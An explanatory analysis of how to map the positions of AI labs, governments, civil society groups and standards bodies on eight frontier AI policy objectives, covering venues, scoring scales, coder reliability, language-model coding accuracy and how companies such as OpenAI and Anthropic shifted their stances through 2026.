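# Mapping what labs, governments, civil society groups and standards bodies want from frontier AI rules, and testing what the map predicts

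## Who writes the rules for frontier AI, and what a map of their objectives shows

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, build them. Since 2023, governments, campaigners, technical committees and the companies themselves have argued over which rules developers should follow, and their positions don't divide neatly into two camps.

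Anthropic sells access to its Claude models but does not release their weights, the numerical parameters that make a model work. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download and run. In July 2026 Meta signed an open letter, published by Microsoft as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The two companies are less clearly divided on export controls. Anthropic left a trade association in September 2026 because the association was lobbying against three bills on chip exports, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Meta has objected to export controls on models, telling the White House in March 2025 that controls on open models would "take the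 U.S. out of that race" with China, as quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Meta has said less about chips. When Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic backed the Gain AI Act, a bill to make chipmakers serve American buyers before countries under arms embargoes, Meta had not commented, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. Then on 29 September 2026 the chief executives of both companies, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, signed the same White House accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its main promises as internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports.

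A map of objectives gives each actor a row and each possible rule a column, and records the actor's position on each rule separately. Labels such as "pro-regulation" or "pro-innovation" would leave out most of this detail.

### The four kinds of actor

An actor is any company, government, institution or group that tries to shape a rule and has a position on it that can be written down. Companies include developers, chipmakers, cloud providers, investors and trade associations. The parts of a government count as separate actors, since a parliament and a ministry often want different things. Civil society covers campaign groups, think tanks, unions and academics who take a public stand. Standards bodies, such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), write technical documents on how to do a thing properly. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute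 for Law & AI, lists more kinds, with separate entries for hardware suppliers, academia, the media and international organisations. Four kinds are enough here because the kind matters mainly for what an actor can do, such as a developer withholding a model or a government passing a law.

An actor's type is a weak guide to what it wants, so the map needs a row for each organisation, and sometimes for parts of one. Axios reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. The signatures are much weaker evidence of what the companies want than of what those employees want.

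Trade associations cause the opposite problem. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which Anthropic left, described its opposition to the chip bills as the "broad consensus position" of its members. Anyone who filled in Anthropic's row from ITI's letters would have recorded the company as opposing three bills it supported.

### Where rules are made

The same actor can be strong in one venue and nearly helpless in another, so it matters who has to agree in each.

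In the European Union, the European Commission drafts almost every law. The elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, then each settle on their own version of the text. Negotiators from all three institutions work out a compromise in private talks called trilogues. The compromise can become law only if a majority in the Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council approve it. A qualified majority is at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. If the Parliament and the Council never agree, the proposal fails.

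Groups can also keep shaping the rules after a law passes. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, the EU's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models four broadly worded duties and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice. Companies can sign the Code, dated July 2025, to show that they comply. A group that lost in the trilogues could therefore try again while experts were drafting the Code, and industry did fight over outside testing at that stage.

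The United States has three venues that matter, and they interfere with one another. In Congress, a bill normally goes through a committee, then both chambers must pass identical text, and the president must sign it unless two thirds of each chamber override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of 100 senators to end debate. To avoid these steps, sponsors often attach a bill to one that Congress can hardly refuse to pass. In September 2026, the three chip bills were in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would make the Commerce Department notify Congress before it licenses exports of sensitive chips to adversary countries. ITI wrote its letter to get lawmakers to remove all three.

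The executive branch can act alone and quickly, and its powers go beyond those used in its June 2026 executive order. The order set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models before release. On 12 June, the government also issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company had to take them offline for nearly three weeks.

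The states are the third venue. California and New York both passed frontier AI laws in 2025. A governor's veto can matter as much as a president's. In California, Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 and signed a lighter one a year later. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, would close or narrow this venue, so a company that asks for it is partly asking to move the debate elsewhere.

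International summits produce non-binding declarations and sometimes company pledges. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading AI companies signed safety commitments, and CSIS counts 20 signatories. The summits have since shifted focus from safety towards investment and adoption, and their hosts renamed them the AI Action Summit (Paris, 2025) and the AI Impact Summit (India, 2026). Governments can also make bilateral agreements, as the United States and China did in September 2026 when they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

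Company promises are quick to agree and hard to enforce because they need only the consent of the companies that make them. President Trump called the September accord "morally binding", but Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported that evening that its scope and enforcement were still unclear. The signatories did write that in time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

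Standards committees are the least visible venue. In the EU, the Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, experts draft it, and national standards bodies comment and vote. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the finished text, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The experts often come from companies, which pay for their time, though other groups can also take part in technical work. NIST, the US government's standards agency, set up a consortium on AI safety whose members included IBM, Intel, ITI, IEEE and a civil rights organisation, the Leadership Conference Education Fund (NIST, 2024). Membership gave no one a vote on a rule, so it is evidence of little more than access.

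Many of the same people and companies turn up in all these places. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, backed the California bill that Newsom vetoed and soon afterwards chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. CSIS finds that largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave their views on all the frameworks it compared, and it partly attributes the rules' similarity to this overlap. This helps with mapping because a position an actor takes in Brussels is some evidence of what it will say in Sacramento, though its power does not carry over in the same way.

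### Position, salience, power and what happens by default

An actor's position on an objective is the point it favours on a scale from 0 (no such rule) to 100 (the strongest version anyone in the debate proposes). Each position needs a source and a date, and the date can matter even within a week. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reported on 22 July 2026 that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that by the following Monday OpenAI, along with Google, had signed the open letter defending them. OpenAI may not have changed its mind much, since the signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But if a map dated OpenAI's position only to "2026", readers couldn't tell which statement it was based on.

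Salience is how much of its effort an actor will put into one objective, again from 0 to 100. Power is how far it could move the outcome if it tried as hard as it could. Lobbying records are a rough guide to both. *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, with export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among its main subjects. The choice of subjects is a sign of salience. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That total is a sign of power. Neither figure is broken down by objective. Power also comes from sources other than money, above all a formal right to refuse. An actor whose consent is legally required for a decision is a veto player.

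The reversion point is what happens if nobody decides anything. On preemption, state laws stay in force. On the chip bills, existing export controls still apply, and the Commerce Department can tighten or loosen them without Congress's approval.

As an invented example, suppose Congress is considering a law on testing models before release. Some developers already allow government testing voluntarily, so the reversion point is 20. The House of Representatives wants 50, the Senate 70 and the president 40, and each prefers outcomes closer to its own position. The president will accept anything between 20 and 60, because 60 is as far above 40 as 20 is below it. The House will accept anything between 20 and 80, and the Senate anything above 20, so a law between 20 and 60 can pass.

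If the president's position moves to 10, the president would rather have no law than any law above 20, while both chambers want more than 20. The result is a stalemate, because there is no option that every actor with a veto prefers to the reversion point. The average position is still above 43, well above the status quo, but that makes no difference unless two thirds of each chamber will override the veto.

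Lobbying matters most when several outcomes are possible. We can extend the earlier example, which has the president at 40, by adding a developer at 25 with power 80 and a campaign group at 90 with power 20. The developer is busy with chip exports and gives testing a salience of 10, while the group works on little besides testing and gives it 90. If power times salience measures influence on the outcome, the group has more than twice the developer's influence.

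A coalition is a set of actors who hold close positions on an objective and act together on it. The second condition excludes many cases of agreement. Zuckerberg said in July 2026 that banning advanced Chinese models would not be "an effective solution", as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Meta's Zuckerberg Warns Against Curbs on Chinese AI Models* (2026), and Amodei published much the same view that week, but nothing suggests that they worked on it together. The 25 organisations on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* did lend their support jointly. Coalitions often include different kinds of actor, and this one includes Meta, Microsoft, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and groups such as Americans for Tax Reform.

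### Building the map and using it

The method has six steps: choosing the objectives; recording each actor's position on each of them, with a date and a source; weighting the positions by power and salience; calculating which outcome, coalition or stalemate should follow; testing the calculation against negotiations that have already ended; and only then forecasting. People drawing up a stakeholder chart tend to skip the testing step, but without it nobody can tell whether the weights are meaningful.

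Eight objectives cover most of the current debate:

- published safety frameworks and incident reports
- testing by government or outsiders before release
- government power to block or license a release
- liability or a duty of care for catastrophic harm
- preemption
- limits on open weights
- export controls on AI chips
- binding international rules

This result can help identify agreements that public disputes hide. Published safety frameworks are the clearest candidate, since CSIS found them in all nine sets of rules it compared, which span the EU, American states and a proposal from Anthropic.

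Another use of the map is to predict deadlock. Compulsory outside evaluation looks much less likely to be adopted than published frameworks. It was in drafts of both the California and New York laws but was removed before the governors signed them, although Illinois has since kept it.

The map can also be used to test claims that a deal is near. In late July 2026 Amodei wrote, in a post for Anthropic, that mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, was "close to a consensus". The claim had some basis. The administration had taken steps towards testing, and the signatories of the open-weights letter, whom Amodei was partly answering, favoured "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". But in the positions recorded by the end of September 2026, there was wide support for testing and no consensus on making it mandatory. The June executive order and the September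 accord were both voluntary, and Rugaber and colleagues reported that on the day of the accord Trump promised that the government would not support calls for "guardrails". Amodei also thought that testing would have to be global to be effective, which adds China to the governments that must agree.

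## Choosing the objectives and reading each actor's position from documents

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. Google's submission, quoted in *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), recommended "supporting federal preemption of state-level laws that would affect frontier AI models". Google was asking the federal government to act and the states to stop, so neither "for regulation" nor "against regulation" describes its position. The labels also hide disagreement among supporters. A group that wants developers to publish their safety plans and a group that wants a licence for every release are both "for regulation", but they could easily take opposite sides on a licensing bill.

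Laws are hard to label for the same reason. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scored policy texts from 0 to 100 on five aims by measuring how close the wording came to a written description of each aim. The EU AI Act got 61 for safety and security and 53 for national security. These scores measure which subjects a law covers but don't distinguish a rule that restricts something from one that exempts it, so they can't be used as positions.

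### The eight objectives and their scales

The table describes three points on the scale for each objective. A coder places an actor on the scale by judging which descriptions come closest to what the actor asked for.

| Objective | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Developers publish and report only what they choose | The largest developers must publish a safety framework and tell the government about serious incidents | Every frontier developer must publish a detailed framework, follow it and report even near misses, with inspections and heavy fines |
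| Testing by government or outsiders before release | Nobody outside the company tests a model before release | Developers must let outsiders test their most capable models for a few named dangers, such as help with biological weapons | Approved outside testers get full access to every frontier model before every release and publish what they find |
| Government power to block or license a release | No government can stop a release | A regulator can stop a particular model if it shows that the model is seriously dangerous | Nobody may release a frontier model without a licence, and the developer must show that it is safe |
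| Liability or a duty of care for catastrophic harm | The law shields developers from claims | Developers must take reasonable care, and pay if they don't and catastrophe follows | Developers pay for any catastrophic harm their models cause, however careful they were, and must carry insurance |
| Preemption | States can pass any AI law they like | Federal law overrides state rules on frontier safety and leaves other AI subjects to the states | Federal law overrides every state law on AI, even where Congress puts nothing in its place |
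| Limits on open weights | Anyone may publish the weights of any model | Developers may not publish weights if tests find dangerous abilities above a set level | Nobody may publish the weights of a frontier model |
| Export controls on AI chips | Chipmakers can sell to anyone | The most advanced chips need a licence for sale to rival countries, and weaker ones don't | Rival countries get no AI chips, whether directly, through third countries or by renting them in the cloud |
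| Binding international rules | Each country decides alone | A treaty sets minimum rules, and each government enforces them at home | An international body inspects developers and can stop training or release in any member country |

Today's law can score above zero. On liability it scores perhaps 20, because people in many places can already sue a developer for ordinary negligence. The scale needs room below the status quo for actors that ask for a legal shield, as the venture capital firm True Ventures did in 2025 when it proposed a law to limit liability.

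The midpoints are the weakest part of the scales. A forecast that averages positions assumes, without proof, that the step from 0 to 50 equals the step from 50 to 100. The practical safeguard is to rerun the forecast with the middle description at 40 and then at 60, and to distrust any result that changes. Choices like these are value judgements as well as technical ones. In the 2026 scoring tool, testing makes up 25% of the safety score and whistleblower protection 10%. Carvão and colleagues interviewed 24 experts about the tool, who found such weights too abstract to criticise as numbers. Descriptions in words give people something more concrete to criticise.

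Any fixed list of objectives also leaves things out. This one has no column for copyright, jobs, energy use or discrimination, although many of the people who wrote to the White House in 2025 cared about little except copyright. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured such omissions in 4,322 replies to an EU consultation about consumer law. A language model matched passages to seven preset topics, or proposed a new topic if none fitted. About 11% of the items fell outside the seven, including some on age verification and complaints about censorship by payment companies. Coders should keep a ninth column for other demands, and give a subject its own scale once actors start trading it against the eight objectives.

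### Why preemption needs its own scale

Preemption concerns who regulates, while most of the other objectives concern what a rule requires. Suppose California has a testing law that scores 50 for strictness. One federal bill overrides it with a national testing rule that scores 70, and another overrides it and requires no testing. Both bills score the same on preemption, but developers face a stricter testing rule under the first and none under the second.

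An actor that supports preemption might want either bill. A coder who combined preemption with other issues in a general strictness score would have to decide whether a preemption score of 100 counted as strict or lax, and either choice would misplace some actors. Opponents of preemption also differ in their reasons. Some campaign groups favor state laws because they are stricter than anything Congress would pass, while others want local experiments and more say for citizens.

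Many positions on preemption are also conditional. A senator may accept it if the federal testing rule scores at least 50 and reject it otherwise. The coder should then make two entries, say 80 with such a rule and 10 without one, and write down the condition. For European actors with no view on whether Congress should override California, the coder should leave the entry blank.

### Whether one dimension is enough

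Using eight scales takes a lot of work, and a single scale might do nearly as well. Three political scientists used one scale, from innovation to protection, to study replies to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI, held the year before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

The consultation drew 1,216 replies. The researchers dropped 460 that didn't identify the sender, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505 organisations. About 40% were businesses. For each organisation, they averaged the answers to six questions about worries, such as safety and discrimination, and to six about possible requirements, such as human oversight, record-keeping and clear liability rules. Answers ran from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). They used linear regression to estimate the average score for each type of organisation.

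| Type of organisation | Concern about AI (1 to 5) | Preferred strictness of rules (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other organisations and wanted laxer rules, and the gap remained when the researchers analysed each question separately. Technology companies wanted rules about as strict as other businesses did (4.06 against 4.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Businesses and other organisations differed more in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. The predicted strictness score for a business fell from 4.4 where the sector was weakest to 4.1 where it was strongest.

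The single dimension separates businesses from everyone else much better than asking who supports regulation, because nearly everybody did, with a mean strictness score of 4.5 out of 5. But the researchers assumed the dimension and tested only whether groups differ along it, not how much disagreement it misses. For example, a firm that answers the six questions 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1 has the same average, 4.17, as a firm that answers 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. If the last question is the one on liability, the first firm thinks liability rules don't matter and the second thinks they matter most. None of the six questions covered open weights, chips or licences.

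An actor can take different positions on subjects that sound alike. In *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, Corti and Siraj (2026) scored European parties from 0 to 5 on environmental protection and on climate policy. The German party AfD got 1.65 on the first and 0.29 on the second. Once the map is filled in, an analyst can rank the actors on each objective and compare the rankings. If two objectives put the actors in nearly the same order, one can be dropped. The rankings for frameworks, testing, licensing and liability may well be similar enough to merge those objectives in a rough map. Those for open weights and chips probably won't be, and preemption should stay a separate objective.

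### Sorting 10,068 comments into six worldviews

Another shortcut is to sort actors into camps. Carvão and colleagues did this with all 10,068 published comments on the AI Action Plan, using six worldviews from their earlier work. Accelerationists want speed and little regulation, and national security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset. Safety advocates worry most about catastrophic risks, responsible AI advocates about fairness and accountability, and the public interest AI camp about rights and who benefits. Open AI innovators favour open models and shared data. The researchers had a language model label each comment with a main worldview, a secondary worldview and a type of sender, using a prompt that included definitions, typical phrases and rules for borderline cases.

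The researchers first compared two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which agreed on about 99% of the institution types and about 85% of the worldviews. They then used Gemini for the full set of comments because it was cheaper, corrected a few mistakes by hand and discarded 485 as off-topic, unserious or too vague.

The 99% agreement is less impressive than it looks because 97% of the comments fell into one class. The final set had 16 comments from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "civil society". Two models that assigned labels at random in those proportions would still agree about 95% of the time. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it would be around 0.8, which is good but not close to perfect. The prompt also listed the 16 Big Tech companies by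 name, which made their comments easy to label.

The civil society class is so broad that its average means little. It includes individuals, universities, governments and campaign groups, but also PepsiCo, JPMorgan Chase and every trade association. Both the US Chamber of Commerce and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, belong to it.

The worldviews have a different problem, because companies belong to several. Carvão and colleagues describe Anthropic as both a safety advocate and a national security hawk, and discuss Meta under accelerationists, open innovators and national security hawks. The two hawks disagree about open weights, since Meta treats openness as an American strength and Anthropic asked for export limits on some models. A worldview is a decent summary of how an actor argues, but it isn't enough to fill in the open weights column.

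The comments record the views of people who chose to write in, many of them creative workers worried about their livelihoods. Those views are worth knowing, but they are weak evidence of what share of the public agrees, so the researchers go too far in calling the comments a representative snapshot of American opinion.

### What each kind of document reveals and hides

**Consultation replies** are the best starting point because many actors answer the same questions at about the same time, but their gaps are easy to overlook. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared AI consultations in three countries. The United States received 326 comments on open model weights in 2024, including 81 from anonymous individuals. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI and published 447, so any map built on the public file misses 63 positions. Colombia received 73, more than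 half of them from academics. An actor with good access to ministers may not reply.

Comments that cite many sources can look more serious than they are. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 US government requests related to AI and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, mass mailings and attachments. They used a language model to extract every cited source. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Thirty-eight commenters, including campaign groups, universities and companies, made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work.

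Tran and colleagues read this as a sign that civil society groups widen the range of options in front of regulators, while businesses narrow it. The data don't show this, because the researchers recorded what each commenter cited but not how it used the source or which policy it supported. When mapping an actor, the number of citations should not affect its position or salience.

**Draft amendments** contain exact wording, so they are the easiest documents to score. But parties often propose amendments they expect to trade away, and a lobby group may have written the text a legislator submits. An amendment is better evidence of an actor's opening bid than of what it would accept.

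**Votes** have consequences for the people who cast them, and they can narrow a position down to a range. Suppose the reversion point on testing is 20 and a bill would set it at 60. A senator who votes yes and prefers outcomes close to their own position must be nearer to 60 than to 20, so their position is above 40. If the same senator had earlier voted against raising the bill to 80, their position is also below 70. The inference fails when the senator is voting on a package, as with the chip bills in the annual defence bill, or when someone votes to make a bill stricter in the hope that it will then collapse.

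**Signatures** on open letters show that an actor could accept a text, usually one written by somebody else. The text tends to be vague because it has to suit many signatories, so the score should be a range. Not signing is even weaker evidence, because the actor may have disagreed, been too slow, or never seen the letter.

Leaked lobby papers come closest to showing what an actor asks for when it expects few readers. But the leaker may have picked the most embarrassing page, or an early draft that the company later dropped. Journalists also chase papers from famous companies, so a map that relies on leaks will make OpenAI look more two-faced than a chemical company that lobbies just as hard. Papers that governments release under freedom of information laws are less biased in this way, but they usually arrive late.

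### From a passage to a score

A passage in Anthropic's submission on the AI Action Plan shows how scoring works. Where the evidence points to grave dangers for national security, the company wrote, developers such as itself "should be required to test their systems for these risks". The relevant objective is testing by government or outsiders before release.

The first coder gives it 50 because the company accepts a legal requirement and names the danger, which is close to the middle description in the table.

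The second coder gives the sentence 30 because it would let developers do the testing themselves, and the scale measures testing by outsiders. The sentence also doesn't mention release, and the duty begins only once there is evidence of a risk, so people could disagree about when it applies. On this reading, Anthropic is asking for slightly more than voluntary government testing, which scores 20.

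The two coders then read the rest of the submission. Anthropic also wanted the government to keep its AI Safety Institute, which tested models, and to sign agreements with companies on national security evaluations. So outsiders would have a role, but by agreement rather than by law. The coders settle on 40 and record a range of 30 to 50, the quotation, the condition about evidence, and the date, which is no later than the deadline of 15 March 2025. They also add to the scale a rule that a duty on developers to test their own models scores no more than 30 unless an outsider checks the results, so the next pair won't have to repeat the argument.

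Dario Amodei's July 2026 post about mandatory testing gets a new entry and doesn't overwrite this one.

To see how often coders disagree across a whole map, researchers use Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the disagreement between coders with the disagreement that random pairing of the same scores would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For scores on a numerical scale, disagreement is the average squared difference between scores. Suppose the two coders give five passages scores of 50 and 30, 20 and 20, 90 and 85, 70 and 60, and 0 and 10. The squared differences are 400, 0, 25, 100 and 100, which average 125. The average squared difference between all possible pairs of the ten scores is 2,045. Alpha is therefore 1 − 125/2,045, or 0.94. Researchers usually accept anything above 0.8.

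Alpha is high even though the coders disagree by 20 points on the first passage. This is because the five positions are far apart, so the coders easily get them in the right order. If a forecast depends on whether Anthropic is at 30 or 50, the map's average reliability does not resolve that disagreement, and the analyst should run the forecast with both values.

### Coding with language models

A map with 50 actors and eight objectives has 400 cells for each date it covers. Language models make it practical to fill them all, and several teams have measured how well the models do this.

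Language models are good at ranking actors. Corti and Siraj had three models score 41 party manifestos from the 2024 European elections, sentence by sentence, and compared 25 of the parties with a survey of experts. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, was 0.82 on the environment and 0.86 on climate. But the models placed parties 0.74 and 0.83 points greener than the experts did, on a scale of 0 to 5. Part of the gap is probably real, since manifestos are promises and experts also judge conduct. The size of the gap varied between models, so part of it comes from them. The models also had each party's name, though the prompt told them not to rely on it, so some of the agreement may come from prior knowledge of the parties.

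Clear definitions of a scale modestly improve agreement between raters. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, used language models to place Middle Eastern and North African parties on scales from −10 to +10, with and without written definitions of the scales. With definitions, the average gap between two raters fell from 2.81 to 2.50 points.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people. Gara's panel of nine models reached an alpha of 0.86, but Gara points out that the models' training data overlaps and that they may all be wrong in the same direction. No statistic calculated from their answers alone can detect that. In a small pilot, giving one model the cited documents changed its scores more than switching to a different model did, so coders should always supply the text and never rely on what a model learned about an actor in training.

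The errors are also uneven across positions. *Stakeholder Suite* (Chenene, Rouhier and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's labels with those of three people, who marked 350 arguments about an energy project as for, against or neutral. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or wrongly includes others. For arguments attributed to particular actors, the model scored 0.94 on opposition but only 0.63 on support, and it mislabelled four in ten supportive arguments. An AI policy map with the same fault would identify opponents more reliably than allies, which matters a good deal if the aim is to find coalitions.

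Commercial models also tend to pick up only the main theme of a long document. When Carvão and colleagues had several of them score the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 gave it 100 for antitrust and almost nothing for industrial policy. Asking about one objective and one passage at a time should reduce this problem.

Newer models would probably do better on most of these tests, and a person checking their work can correct the remaining errors. Bertaglia and colleagues required a word-for-word quotation to support every code, and 99.1% of the quotations matched the source. A genuine quotation can still be given the wrong score, but a second coder can see that in seconds. A sensible routine is to have models find and score passages, and to have people score a random sample without seeing the models' answers and decide every cell that could change the forecast.

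### Errors that distort the map

The case of Anthropic and ITI is a reason never to fill in a member's cells from its trade association's statements. Tran and colleagues found that associations cite legal sources at over three times the rate of businesses. Their letters are therefore often more precise than anything the members publish, so coders will be tempted to borrow from them. If a company and its association both have rows, the association's power should include only what it adds to its members' power, so that the same power isn't counted twice.

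**Public support with private opposition.** Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google have both called publicly for AI regulation, while companies that lobby policymakers typically ask for voluntary, less strict rules. Both positions can be sincere, because "regulation" covers everything from a reporting form to a licence. Gara handles a similar problem by recording what a party declares separately from what it does in power. The map can do the same, with one entry for the public position and another for the position in lobbying papers, amendments and votes. The second is the better guide to a negotiation, and a large gap between the two is worth reporting in itself.

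Reading silence as neutrality distorts the average position. Suppose three actors are at 80, 90 and 100 on an objective and two have said nothing. The average of the known positions is 90. If the coder puts the silent actors at 50, it drops to 74, and if the coder puts them at 0, it drops to 54. Neither figure describes anyone's view. Gara calls the result of coding silence as 50 a "phantom centrist position". A silent actor's cell should stay blank, with a note on whether the actor has no stake in the question or has one and is keeping quiet. A quiet actor with a lot to lose may be working through an association, so the coder should check it again before making the forecast.

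Each recorded position needs a date because actors change. Some change so much that they need more than one row. Gara, for example, treats the Ba'ath party of 1947 and the Assad government that later ruled in its name as separate actors. For AI companies, dating each statement is usually enough. Dates matter most when an analyst tests the method on a negotiation that has already ended, because only documents from before the decision may count. Many actors welcome a deal once it is done, so a coder who uses those later statements will place them close to the outcome and make the forecast look far better than it was.

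## What AI developers and their investors want

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws. On 9 September 2026 it endorsed four state bills and asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. This section starts with what each company wrote in 2025 to show how far it has moved.

### Where the companies stood in early 2025

Most of the large companies wanted federal preemption of state AI laws. OpenAI warned the White House about a "patchwork of regulations that risks bogging down innovation", and Meta complained about the complexity of state laws, according to Carvão and colleagues, who read 45 of the submissions on the AI Action Plan closely. Google also asked for preemption, and it supported "model cards and technical reports", which describe what a model can do, as long as companies could keep their trade secrets. Microsoft preferred sector-by-sector rules that built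 on existing law and on NIST's voluntary risk management framework.

Anthropic was the exception. It wanted mandatory testing for national security risks and strict chip controls. It proposed agreements between governments that would require countries with a high risk of chip smuggling to match US export controls. It also wanted limits on powerful models outside allied countries, and warned that the theft of a single frontier model could "collapse the export control regime". Meta, by contrast, opposed export controls on open models.

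Investors were the most hostile to regulation. Andreessen Horowitz wanted to spare developers "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear". True Ventures called mandatory assessments of an algorithm's effects a "gut punch to startups". The General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of another venture firm, was milder and wanted a national standard to replace state laws, mainly because start-ups can't afford to follow dozens of them.

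### What changed in 2026

OpenAI's position moved furthest. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2023, for a summit in Britain, OpenAI described a system in which its own teams did nearly all the safety work and outsiders helped to test models. Two years later it still wanted governments to rely on what it had already promised. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California not to duplicate the EU's Code of Practice, which it had just said it would sign, or the federal evaluations it had volunteered for. That position scores about 20 on the testing scale.

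By July 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was praising the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, uses the term "reverse federalism" for states passing matching laws that Congress can later turn into a national one. He still warned states against "policy creep" and wanted them to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Eight weeks later OpenAI was more open to a state role in such reviews. The bills it endorsed, listed by Lehane (2026) in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, include one that would set up a process in California for approving independent assessors of AI risk. OpenAI would still rather have Congress do this, and Lehane attributed the company's change of mind to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

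Anthropic used to ask for rules that make developers publish information, and now asks for rules that require testing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but couldn't tell what form they would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed the real dangers. It therefore asked for transparency, which would at least produce evidence. Amodei thinks that evidence now exists, above all in Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. He now compares AI to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests and which a regulator can ground.

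Anthropic (2026) turned this into a framework in June. Developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. They would publish a risk report every six months and report critical incidents within 15 days. An independent evaluator would get access to the most capable models and publish a review of each risk report. If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, a government agency could fine the developer or stop it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem.

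The framework also ruled out preemption unless Congress passes a law at least as strong. Even then, Anthropic would let federal law replace state rules only on the subjects Congress regulates, and complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits.

Since September, Anthropic has been pushing for rules on how fast AI develops, which none of the eight scales covers. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei's November essay proposes a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had responded favourably to the first essay. By December, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.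 For now, pacing belongs in the column for other demands.

The other companies have changed less. Google, Meta and Microsoft defended open weights in the July 2026 letter, much as Meta had in 2025. Zuckerberg signed the September accord, which committed Meta to an external auditor, but the commitment was voluntary.

### Comparing words with lobbying

The comparison became possible for Anthropic in October 2026, when *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic confirmed the draft was its own, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people.

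The procedure for blocking a model is also demanding. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court with its own case, separate from the independent evaluator's findings. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Evaluators could certify themselves. The draft would also override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

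The June framework already included some of this, with going through the courts as one of several optional safeguards against abuse of power. The treatment of evaluators is a bigger change, because in June Anthropic wanted government standards for them and suggested licences. It's hard to see how the draft could meet Anthropic's condition for preemption.

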